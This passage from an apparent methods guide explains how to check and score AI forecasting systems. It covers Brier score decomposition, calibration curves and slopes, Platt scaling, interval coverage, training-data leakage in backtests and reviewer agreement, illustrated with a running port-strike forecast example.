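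Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts individually and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both were significantly more accurate before that correction. The scoring rule uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price in the prompt, although the article describes the comparison as being with the price that the forecasters "were handed". The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so the test is harder than the description suggests. The count of 204 out of 273 uses the earlier price, but Dominus didn't test whether those differences were larger than chance would produce.

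A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. In one leading entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price, but half of all the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Independent forecasters would often agree on questions that are nearly settled. The superforecasters also had the market prices, and some mentioned them in their rationales.

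A reviewer with access to the system can rerun the forecast with the market price removed from the source file and prediction markets blocked in its searches, as Yuan, Alur and colleagues did for their forecaster. News articles may still quote the price, so the rationale is worth checking for mentions of it. If the forecast hardly changes, its agreement with the market counts as a second opinion, though traders and the system may still have relied on the same news. If it changes a lot, the reader may as well use the market price.

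### How the forecast might be wrong

In a pre-mortem, a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and works out the most likely reasons. Liptay and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten habits of good forecasters by how prominent each was in the rationales of their agents and their stronger forecaster. The habit of analyzing how the forecast might fail, or analyzing earlier failures, ranked in the top three in 37.8% of the stronger forecaster's rationales and 9.5% of the Opus agent's.

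The comparison doesn't show that asking for a pre-mortem would make forecasts more accurate. The stronger forecaster's rationales followed a set structure, while the agent's had no required format. A structure with room for possible failures makes them prominent whether or not they affect the forecast number.

The ranking also exaggerates the difference. Only three habits can be in the top three for each rationale, so when one drops out, another must replace it. The search for information was in the top three for 94.3% of the Opus agent's rationales but only 38.0% of the stronger forecaster's, which left many more places for other habits in the stronger forecaster's rankings. The ranking also came from a single reading by one model.

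Liptay and colleagues list other ways to improve accuracy, including averaging several runs, correcting forecasts with past calibration data and asking about a longer time window first. Any of these could explain a better Brier score even if a pre-mortem had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that isolating the effect of one habit is hard, partly because a model told to give something more attention may not do so.

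Schoenegger and colleagues tested a pre-mortem prompt and found that it improved the Brier score by 0.008 in their main analysis, which was not significant. A simpler analysis gave an improvement of 0.013, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of prompts. Combining the pre-mortem with a prompt to imagine different scenarios gave no significant improvement either. A small benefit is still possible, especially in newer models. Research on people is more encouraging. Liptay and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which training in similar forecasting principles improved accuracy by 6% to 12%, although the training covered many habits at once.

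A pre-mortem is still useful because it gives the reviewer something to check, as long as it is specific. If it says the forecast will fail unless members meet before 31 March, the reviewer can check the union's calendar. A warning that "unexpected developments could change the outcome" fits any forecast and adds nothing. A failure scenario may be there only because the prompt required one, as Metaculus's prompt does, so the reviewer should ask whether the scenario is specific and whether the probability leaves enough room for it. If a rationale describes three plausible ways for a strike to fall through but the forecast still gives the strike a 97% chance, that figure probably doesn't account for them.

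### The port-strike brief

Suppose the reviewer runs the original system eight more times on the same source file. Five runs give 78% to 88%, and their rationales treat the three outlets as separate sources. The other three runs give 42% to 55%, and their rationales treat the outlets as one source because they reprint the same story. The forecasts differ because of how the runs count the outlets, which the reviewer has already checked, so the reviewer has no reason to average the eight numbers. The three lower forecasts are compatible with the reviewer's 46%, but they can't confirm it independently because they come from the same file.

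No market covers this strike. The 70% forecast for 30 April no longer contradicts anything, because it is above 46%, but the system may have reached it by the same double counting. The reviewer should leave the forecast out of the brief until someone has checked its rationale.

The original brief doesn't mention any way its forecast could fail. The reviewer can add two that a reader could watch for:

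> The probability will fall sharply if the members' meeting turns out to be after 31 March. It will rise if the talks end without a new date.

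## Scoring forecasts once outcomes are known

By 1 April the grain trader knows whether the union called an indefinite strike, and the reviewer can calculate Brier scores for the two forecasts. If the strike happened, the original 85% scores 0.02 and the revised 46% scores 0.29. If it didn't, they score 0.72 and 0.21. A better score on one outcome is very weak evidence that a forecast was better.

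Suppose the true chance was 46%. The strike still happens 46% of the time, and whenever it does, the 85% forecast gets the better score. The worse forecast therefore wins almost as often as it loses. It does worse on average only because it loses by more than it wins by. For a stated probability $p$ and a true chance $q$, the average cost of the error is

$$\text{extra Brier score} = (p-q)^2 = (0.85-0.46)^2 \approx 0.152$$

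The formula also helps interpret small differences between systems. Liptay and colleagues point out that an advantage of 0.010 is equivalent to being 10 percentage points closer on every question, or 50 points closer on one question in 25.

### How many outcomes a reviewer needs

Suppose 20 independent events each have a 46% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 85% for every event has only about a 3% chance of beating one who says 46%. In practice nobody knows the true chances, so the reviewer has to compare the stated probability with the number of events that happened. If 85% is right for each of 20 independent events, about 17 should happen.

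| Events that happened, out of 20 | Chance of that many or fewer if 85% is right |
|---|---|
| 15 | 17% |
| 13 | 2% |
| 11 | 0.1% |

If 15 of 20 forecasts made with 85% confidence come true, the success rate is ten points below the stated confidence, but a well-calibrated system would do that badly or worse in about one batch in six. If only 11 came true, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

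A batch of 20 forecasts can also be too small to reveal serious overconfidence. If events to which a system assigns an 85% probability happen 70% of the time, only about 39% of batches will have 13 or fewer events that happen. The margin of error around 85% is about 16 points with 20 forecasts, 7 points with 100 and 3.5 points with 400.

These figures assume independent events. If 20 forecasts concern strikes at ports in the same round of wage talks, one national settlement could end most of the disputes at once. The formula for dependent reports also applies to outcomes. With a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes, 20 forecasts provide about as much information as four independent ones.

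*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions asked in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who would win the presidential election in November 2024. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain would have had roughly an even chance of an excellent score on the whole set. When many systems compete, the top scorer may be one whose gamble paid off, and its score then overstates its skill. According to the paper, it is unclear whether AI forecasters gamble in this way. A reviewer can guard against mistaking a lucky gamble for skill by looking at results from several periods with different starting dates.

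### Splitting the Brier score

With enough outcomes, the reviewer can split the Brier score to see what kind of error a system makes. Put the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts in group $k$, $f_k$ their stated probability, $o_k$ the share of those events that happened, and $\bar{o}$ the share of all $N$ events that happened. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{refinement}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

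Reviewers first group forecasts by the probability given. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened. Refinement is how far those shares differ from the overall rate, so higher is better. Base uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest when half the events happen.

Suppose a system forecast 20 strikes, of which 8 happened.

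| Forecast | Number | Share that happened | Squared calibration gap | Squared distance from the overall 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 70% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 10 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.025 | 0.09 |

Base uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.175. Someone who said 40% for every strike would score 0.24, with no calibration error and no refinement. The system's forecasts are more useful despite being worse calibrated.

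In an example from Paleka and colleagues, one forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because 20% of the favourites win rather than 10%, but has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

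The base uncertainty term differs between sets of questions, so their Brier scores are not directly comparable. A set full of events that almost never happen gives everyone a low score.

### The best-calibrated agent was the least accurate

Liptay and colleagues report this split for the agents they tested on Bench to the Future 2. They ran each model twice, first as an agent that searched for information itself and then with research summaries it could not add to.

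| Model | Brier, own research | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier, supplied summaries | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

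The agent built on xAI's Grok model had the lowest calibration error and the worst Brier score. Events happened about as often as its probabilities implied, but those probabilities did little to separate the events that happened from those that didn't. It trailed the other agents in this ability, called refinement, by much more than it led them in calibration. Its calibration lead is small and may be partly luck, and technical failures meant it answered only 1,300 of the 1,417 questions.

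Grok lost its lead in calibration when it worked from the supplied summaries. Its calibration error rose from 0.003 to 0.020 while its refinement rose from 0.039 to 0.056, and the two changes almost cancelled out in the Brier score. Liptay and colleagues could not explain why calibration got worse. But the result shows that calibration depends on the whole system, including its search tools and prompt, so a supplier's figures for a model may not hold once a customer connects it to different sources.

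### Calibration curves, bins and slopes

A calibration curve shows the probability ranges in which forecasts are miscalibrated. The reviewer sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and plots each bin's average forecast against the share of its events that happened. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) provides data for such a curve. Nel built KalshiBench from 300 questions that resolved on the American prediction market Kalshi in October and November 2025, and tested five models on it. The table combines the ten bins for Claude Opus 4.5 into five.

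| Forecast | Number | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

Claude was overconfident at both ends. Events it forecast as very unlikely happened about twice as often as predicted, and events it forecast as very likely failed to happen about three times as often as predicted. On a chart, the first point would be above the diagonal and the last below it. At low probabilities, a point above the diagonal means the forecasts were too close to 0%, and so overconfident, although some charts, including FutureSearch's, label everything above the diagonal underconfident.

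Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap without squaring:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,|f_k-o_k|$$

Here $f_k$ is the average forecast in bin $k$. Using ten bins, Nel reports an ECE of 0.120 for Claude, a typical gap of 12 percentage points. The ECE falls to 0.103 with the five bins in the table and to 0.078 with two bins split at 50%, because forecasts that were too high cancel out forecasts that were too low within the same bin.

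With many narrow bins, each bin contains only a few forecasts, so the share of events that happened will differ from the average forecast by luck. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same 300 forecasts as Claude would get an ECE of about 0.06 with ten bins. A reviewer should therefore compare ECEs only if they were calculated with the same bins and similar numbers of forecasts.

The calibration slope avoids bins. The reviewer takes the natural logarithm of each forecast's odds and fits a line by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

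$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = A\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + B$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $q$ is the fitted chance that the event happens. A slope $A$ below 1 means overconfidence, because the real odds are closer to even than the stated odds, and a slope above 1 means underconfidence. A nonzero intercept $B$ means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low. The forecasts for the mathematical conjectures had mainly this error, since dividing all the odds by 14 changes the intercept and leaves the slope at 1.

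A rough fit to the five rows for Claude gives a slope of about 0.5, far enough below 1 that chance is an unlikely explanation. With a slope of 0.5 and no intercept, a stated 85% corresponds to about 70%, and a stated 5% to about 19%. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the reviewer has to move them slightly toward 50% before fitting.

### A confidence score with two meanings

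The other models on KalshiBench look far worse calibrated than Claude, with ECEs of up to 0.395. Nel concludes that they are severely overconfident and that extended reasoning worsens calibration, since GPT-5.2 did worst while using its longest reasoning setting.

Much of that result probably comes from the prompt, which called for a yes-or-no answer and then a "confidence" from 0 to 100 that the answer is yes. A model that gives "no" a 90% probability should write 10, but it could easily write 90.

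| Model | ECE | "No" answers | Forecasts below 50% | Average confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one forecast below 50%, so it was almost certainly stating its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of the event. The outcomes also suggest this, since only 34% of events with forecasts of 90% or more happened, but its yes-or-no answers were right 72% of the time when its confidence was above 90%.

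The last two columns avoid this problem because they count a forecast of 10% as 90% confidence in "no". The gap between them is about 15 points for GPT-5.2, 16 for Qwen, 12 for Kimi, 9 for DeepSeek and 5 for Claude. All five models were still overconfident by this measure, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out, and the evidence that reasoning harms calibration is much weaker than Nel suggests. A reviewer who collects forecasts for scoring should ask for one number, the probability that the event happens, and check a few of these numbers against the rationales given for them.

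### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

Part of the difference between the calibration errors of 0.005 on Bench to the Future 2 and 0.120 on KalshiBench comes from how they are calculated. The first averages the squared gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, while the second averages the gaps without squaring them. Squaring the gaps in Nel's ten KalshiBench bins gives Claude Opus 4.5 a calibration error of about 0.020.

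Search access accounts for more of the gap. Nel's models received only the question and its description. When Liptay and colleagues stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from searching and gave it summaries instead, its calibration error was 0.015, close to 0.020. Sample size also widens the gap, because luck alone adds about 0.006 to the squared error with 300 questions and about 0.001 with 1,417.

The questions were also very different. Sport, politics and entertainment made up more than 60% of KalshiBench, while Bench to the Future 2 has more questions about regulation, diplomacy and markets. Claude's refinement on KalshiBench was only about 0.034, roughly half its successor's with supplied summaries, as one would expect of a model that had to forecast sports results without recent news. The Claude versions also differed, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap each cause explains.

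Bench to the Future 2 is the closer comparison for a report from a system that searches, while KalshiBench is a better guide to what happens when a chatbot is asked for a probability with search turned off.

### Newer models

FutureSearch tested newer models between June and August 2026 on Bench to the Future 3, which has 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 with numeric answers. On the yes-or-no questions, the Brier scores were 0.116 for Claude Opus 5, 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.137 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.139 for GPT-5.6 Sol. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several agents' forecasts, scored 0.112.

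The ranking doesn't compare the models on quite equal terms, because FutureSearch ran the Claude models at very high effort, Sol at medium and Astra at low. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 on the earlier benchmark, but the questions changed, so the difference doesn't prove an improvement. A lower Brier score can come from better calibration or better refinement, and the leaderboard doesn't separate the two.

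Other studies of 2026 models suggest that calibration depends heavily on the task. In the World Cup study, the probabilities for wins, draws and losses had no consistent bias, while in the conjecture study GPT-5.6 Sol expected six times as many successes as it achieved. An organisation that wants to know how well calibrated a system is on port strikes will have to score the system's forecasts of port strikes.

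### Coverage of numerical intervals

Situation reports often contain ranges, such as "between 4,000 and 6,000 people displaced (90% interval)". The equivalent of calibration for a range is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Coverage should be about 90% for a system's 90% intervals.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage with FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Models gave their answers as powers of ten. On average, their 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time.

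Asking for a higher confidence level barely improved coverage. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained 63% of the answers when the target was 90%, 59% when it was 95% and 64% when it was 99%. A "99%" range from such a model therefore deserves no more trust than a "90%" one. Epstein and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they used only part of the range of possible values and left out the extremes, which would explain why coverage stops rising. They tested small, older models on questions about fixed facts, so the 65% is not an estimate for today's best forecasting systems.

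They also repaired the intervals with conformal prediction, a way of widening new intervals according to how badly earlier ones missed:

1. Collect $n$ earlier intervals whose true values are now known.
2. For each, record how far the true value fell outside the interval, using a negative number if it was inside.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is 0.1 for a 90% interval.
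4. Extend the new interval by that distance at both ends.

With 19 earlier forecasts of how long a strike would last, the reviewer takes the 18th smallest distance. If that is 6 days, a new interval of 10 to 20 days widens by 6 days at each end, to 4 to 26 days. A 99% interval needs at least 99 earlier outcomes, which few organisations will have for one kind of event.

The correction brought coverage close to the target for all the main models tested, but it works only if the new questions resemble the old ones. It also widens every interval by the same amount. This makes sense when the answers are powers of ten but not when they mix deaths with tonnes of grain, so the reviewer should correct each type of quantity separately.

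High coverage is easy to achieve with very wide intervals. The Winkler score discourages this by adding the interval's width to a penalty of $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, missing by one day adds as much to the score as making the interval 20 days wider. On FermiEval, the correction improved the score even though it widened the intervals.

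### Correcting forecasts from a track record

A slope below 1 suggests an obvious remedy for probabilities, which is to apply the fitted line to new forecasts. This is Platt scaling. In terms of odds, the correction is

$$\text{corrected odds} = e^{B} \times (\text{stated odds})^{A}$$

With $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0$, the correction takes the square root of the odds. A forecast of 85% has odds of 5.7 to 1, which become 2.4 to 1, or about 70%.

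Metaculus tried this on bots' forecasts from two of its quarterly tournaments. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The first gain is about what a forecaster would get from removing a 13-percentage-point error from every forecast, which is a lot for a formula with two parameters.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) found similar benefits on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, another prediction market, using a variant that replaces the log-odds in the formula with the probability itself. For Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced the ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. The model's AUROC, which measures how well forecasts rank events, stayed at 0.723. Platt scaling keeps forecasts in the same order as long as the slope is positive, so it can't improve a system's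 ability to distinguish more likely strikes from less likely ones.

Averaging several runs can improve the ranking. With Qwen3-32B, Dai and colleagues reduced the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143 by averaging ten runs, and to 0.142 by Platt scaling. Averaging raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700 but left an ECE of 0.097, while Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.079 and left AUROC unchanged. The two methods correct different faults, so there is reason to use both. The gain from averaging can be smaller, as with Claude Sonnet 4, where averaging three runs improved the Brier score by only 0.003.

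Averaging different agents' forecasts helped on Bench to the Future 2 for the same reason. On the 1,367 questions that all of the agents completed, the average of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the best single agent. The average had higher refinement (0.081 vs. 0.075) but slightly worse calibration error (0.007 vs. 0.005). Liptay and colleagues' stronger forecaster had the same refinement as the average and a calibration error of only 0.002, but they caution that it may be overfitted to these questions.

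A cap is a cruder correction that replaces every forecast beyond some limit, such as 95%, with the limit itself. If an event happens, changing its forecast from 99% to 95% adds 0.002 to the squared gap. If it doesn't, the change subtracts 0.078. The cap therefore improves the average score on the system's 99% forecasts only if more than about 3% of those events don't happen.

When Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its autumn 2025 tournament, prizewinners who capped their forecasts tended to score higher than prizewinners who didn't ($r = 0.48$). This is only a correlation, and people who use caps may be more careful in other ways. A cap also limits the damage when a question is resolved wrongly. Paleka and colleagues show that such errors can make capped forecasts score better than the true probabilities on the logarithmic score, another common measure, which penalizes confident misses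 even more heavily. Some of the benefit of capping in a tournament may therefore come from protection against these errors rather than from reducing overconfidence.

### When a correction makes forecasts worse

Dai and colleagues also applied corrections learned from Metaculus and Polymarket to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Platt scaling made Qwen3-32B's forecasts worse, raising its ECE from 0.097 to 0.148 and its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve instead of a formula, also failed.

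The likely cause is that events happen more often on some platforms than on others. In Nel's collection of Kalshi questions, 42% resolved yes, and the scores in Dai and colleagues' study suggest a much lower share on the other two platforms. A correction fitted to those two platforms lowers forecasts because most events there don't happen. It will also lower forecasts on Kalshi, where that makes them worse.

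Dai and colleagues' alternative is a small language model that takes both the question and the forecast as input. They trained it on outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. On the Kalshi questions, it reduced Qwen3-32B's ECE to 0.059 and its Brier score to 0.228. These results are encouraging, but few organisations will have the thousands of resolved questions that the team used for training.

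A reviewer with a smaller record can still fit Platt scaling to older forecasts, then check it on more recent ones before using it. The record must include a range of probabilities, because a reviewer can't estimate a slope from 20 forecasts of 85%. It should also contain the same kind of question as the new forecast, because a correction fitted to forecasts of share prices may not work for forecasts of strikes.

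### Leaked outcomes

Building a record from live forecasts can take months or years. Pastcasting provides one immediately by using questions whose outcomes are already known, but any outcomes that reach the system will make it look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues describe three ways this can happen.

Testing a system only on questions that already have an answer can reveal what the answer is. For example, a test run in August might ask whether a strike that began in May will last until December. If the question already has an answer, it must be no, because the question would still be open if the strike were still going. In one published set of questions, at least 10% were trivial for this kind of reason.

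A search engine can return later information despite a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting the results to January through September. One result was labeled as being from January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Later events can also raise an old page's ranking. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute. Saving the pages when the question is written, as FutureSearch does, keeps out later edits.

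A model's own training data may include the outcome. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date when the training data are supposed to end, but Paleka and colleagues call this date "more of a guideline than a guarantee". They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, appeared to use later information when forecasting as of October 2025.

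Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort scores. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction $w$ of the way to the true outcome, which removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the squared error. If the forecast would have been 40% without the leak and the event happened, the squared error would have been 0.36. Moving halfway to the truth raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the squared error to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. Leaks reduce the error most on surprising outcomes, where the forecast would otherwise have been furthest from the truth.

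The usual test for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that a drop in scores doesn't prove leakage, because a model legitimately has more information about the months just before its cutoff than about later ones. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which an auditor would interpret as leakage. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, since leakage and changes in real forecasting skill can offset each other.

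They propose two better tests. One looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, on the assumption that real forecasting skill changes gradually. The other compares the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes, and counts as leakage only the part of the change that the second model doesn't share. With these tests, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual comparison, but they did find one clear sign of leakage elsewhere.

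FutureSearch had to check for leakage on Bench to the Future 3 because Claude Opus 5's cutoff of May 2026 falls in the same period as the questions. It asked the model about five hard-to-guess events from that May, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and the model got none right. Claude Opus 5's lead over other models was also no larger on the questions closest to its cutoff, and it made fewer forecasts with at least 98% certainty than most of them did. None of these checks is conclusive alone, but together they make substantial leakage unlikely. FutureSearch acknowledges that the model's more recent knowledge of the news may still have helped it search.

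*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not work. The paper instead splits a rationale into separate claims and establishes when each became known. A reviewer who has already checked a report claim by claim can do the same by noting the date each claim became known and looking for any later than the forecast.

### Which questions enter the test

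Even a clean test can be a poor guide to how well a system will forecast the reviewer's own questions. Paleka and colleagues found that half of the 6,402 questions in an early version of ForecastBench came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates. A system could do well on those questions by extrapolating trends in violence, which requires no understanding of how unions negotiate.

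Questions that researchers write from news articles have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Some are also too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. The detail suggests that something like that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set.

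An organisation can introduce the same bias into its own record. If staff score a forecast only when they happen to see the outcome in the news, they will score forecasts of strikes that took place more often than forecasts of strikes that didn't. A system that overstates the risk of strikes will then look better calibrated than it is. Listing the forecasts before the outcomes are known and scoring every one on its deadline prevents this.

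### The port-strike brief

Suppose the union calls the strike on 28 March. The original 85% scores better than the reviewer's 46% on this event, but three reprints of one story still count as one source. The reviewer records both scores and does not change the method until many more outcomes are known.

Suppose too that the organisation has a log of 200 earlier strike forecasts by the same system, and that fitting Platt scaling to them gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0. This correction would have turned the 85% into 70%. That is a reasonable figure for someone who has seen only the forecast probability and not the evidence behind it. It is still well above 46% because the correction reflects the system's average overconfidence, and this forecast had an unusually bad error in its evidence.

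The reviewer shouldn't apply the same correction to the 46%, because that number came from a different method, which will need its own record.

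## How reliable human and AI reviewers are, and what a review should record

The reviewer has rewritten nearly every sentence of the port-strike brief. A second reviewer with the same source file might have made different corrections, and an AI reviewer might have approved the original. Before relying on a review, an organisation needs to know whether other reviewers would agree with it and whether approved reports are any more accurate.

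### Whether reviewers agree

Most of the evidence on agreement comes from the American Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose probability scale the reviewer used to check the wording. The directive also sets nine standards for good analysis, such as describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing logically. ODNI's evaluators rate reports on each standard, usually as poor, fair, good or excellent.

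*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) describes two controlled experiments on whether people apply these standards consistently. Postgraduates in London marked reports on invented intelligence problems, using eight of the nine standards. In the first experiment, they had about half an hour to read the rating scale before marking. In the second, new students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on marks for a practice report.

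The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement between raters. It is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between reports rather than between raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent.

| | Without training | After 45 minutes' training |
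|---|---|---|
| Raters | 41 | 36 |
| Reports | 27 | 13 (10 of them with three raters) |
| ICC for three raters | 0.294 | 0.612 |
| 95% interval | −0.330 to 0.654 | −0.101 to 0.894 |
| Correlation with experts' marks | 0.293 | 0.614 |

Training seems to have helped, but both intervals are wide enough to include zero. The second experiment may also exaggerate the benefit, for two reasons. Marcoci and colleagues chose its 13 reports because raters had disagreed about them most in the first experiment, and agreement on such reports would probably have risen a little even without training. The students who marked each report had also just practised together, so they may have shared an interpretation that other groups didn't.

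The "experts" were members of the research team who had worked on the same problems and written reports on them. Even after training, the students disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgements and the quality of the argument, which are the standards closest to the checks on facts and inference.

### Pooling several reviewers

A larger experiment, *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), avoided some of these problems. After two hours of joint training, 15 people with experience of marking essays rated the same 64 reports over four days. The ICC for a single rater was only 0.366, but averaging several raters' marks gave much more consistent results.

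A standard formula predicts the gain from averaging. If one rater's reliability is $R_1$, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

| Raters | ICC in the experiment | ICC from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.634 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters. An organisation can use the formula to choose its own number after a trial in which several people review the same texts. Improving the questions can be cheaper than adding raters. When the researchers dropped the standard on charts and other visual material, agreement among three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as if they had doubled the number of raters.

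Reviewers can agree on the wrong mark for a forecast, for example when all three fail to notice that three outlets reprinted one story. The reports in both studies also answered self-contained puzzles, and real intelligence reports are probably harder to mark.

### Objections to the official rating scale

Tim van Gelder, whose research group ran these experiments, has raised several objections to the scale. Some standards cover more than one thing, so a rater might have to give a single mark to a report that describes its sources thoroughly but never mentions its methods. Other standards overlap. Choosing the best explanation of the evidence involves considering alternatives, so a report that ignores alternatives can lose marks under two standards for the same fault.

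Adding up the marks can also give a high total to a report with terrible logic if it does well on everything else. Van Gelder discusses replacing the sum with a rule, such as requiring excellent logic and at least good marks elsewhere for an "excellent" report, which seems sensible. However, a rule-based total didn't clearly improve agreement in the London experiments. After training, its ICC was lower than that of simple addition for three raters (0.491 against 0.612) and slightly higher for two (0.514 against 0.473).

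The scale is also slow to use. Its 26 pages may give novices too little help and still make experts check things they would notice at once. Van Gelder suggests a rater could start from full marks and deduct points for specific faults. That would save time, but the rater would find few faults in a report that made hardly any judgements.

Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the intelligence services' norms came from influential insiders, were never systematically tested for validity, and may even make analysis worse.

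It is still reasonable to keep the standards. Trained raters can apply them fairly consistently in groups, and their marks broadly matched the experts'. Any replacement can now be compared against these results. Van Gelder himself sees grounds for "cautious optimism" about reliability. The standards are useful as a list of things to examine, but neither experiment tested whether reports with high marks make more accurate forecasts.

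### Good reasoning and accurate forecasts

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that link in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, using 55,463 human forecasts with written rationales from a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns, such as relying on gut feeling, oversimplifying or using past frequencies. A statistical model combined the scores into one mark.

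The correlation between a rationale's mark and the accuracy of its forecast was 0.19, so the mark accounted for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Luck affects every outcome, which limits how high the correlation could be. When the researchers averaged over each forecaster's work in a season, it rose to 0.51. Past accuracy predicted a forecaster's future accuracy better than the marks did (0.70 against 0.55), but it requires a track record.

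The marks were mainly useful for finding bad forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by mark. The average Brier score relative to other forecasters improved by 0.09 from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.02 across the top three groups. A reviewer can reasonably distrust a forecast with very poor reasoning, but has little reason to trust one with excellent reasoning much more than one with decent reasoning.

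On the forecasts that had both, human ratings of the rationale correlated less with accuracy (0.07) than GPT-4o's marks did (0.23). But GPT-4o had two advantages in this comparison. It was given the forecast probability along with the rationale, while the human raters saw only the rationale, and whether the probability matched the rationale was one of the most informative patterns. The researchers had also fitted GPT-4o's combined mark to past accuracy, which nobody had done with the human ratings. In a second dataset, human ratings and GPT-4o's marks predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts about equally well.

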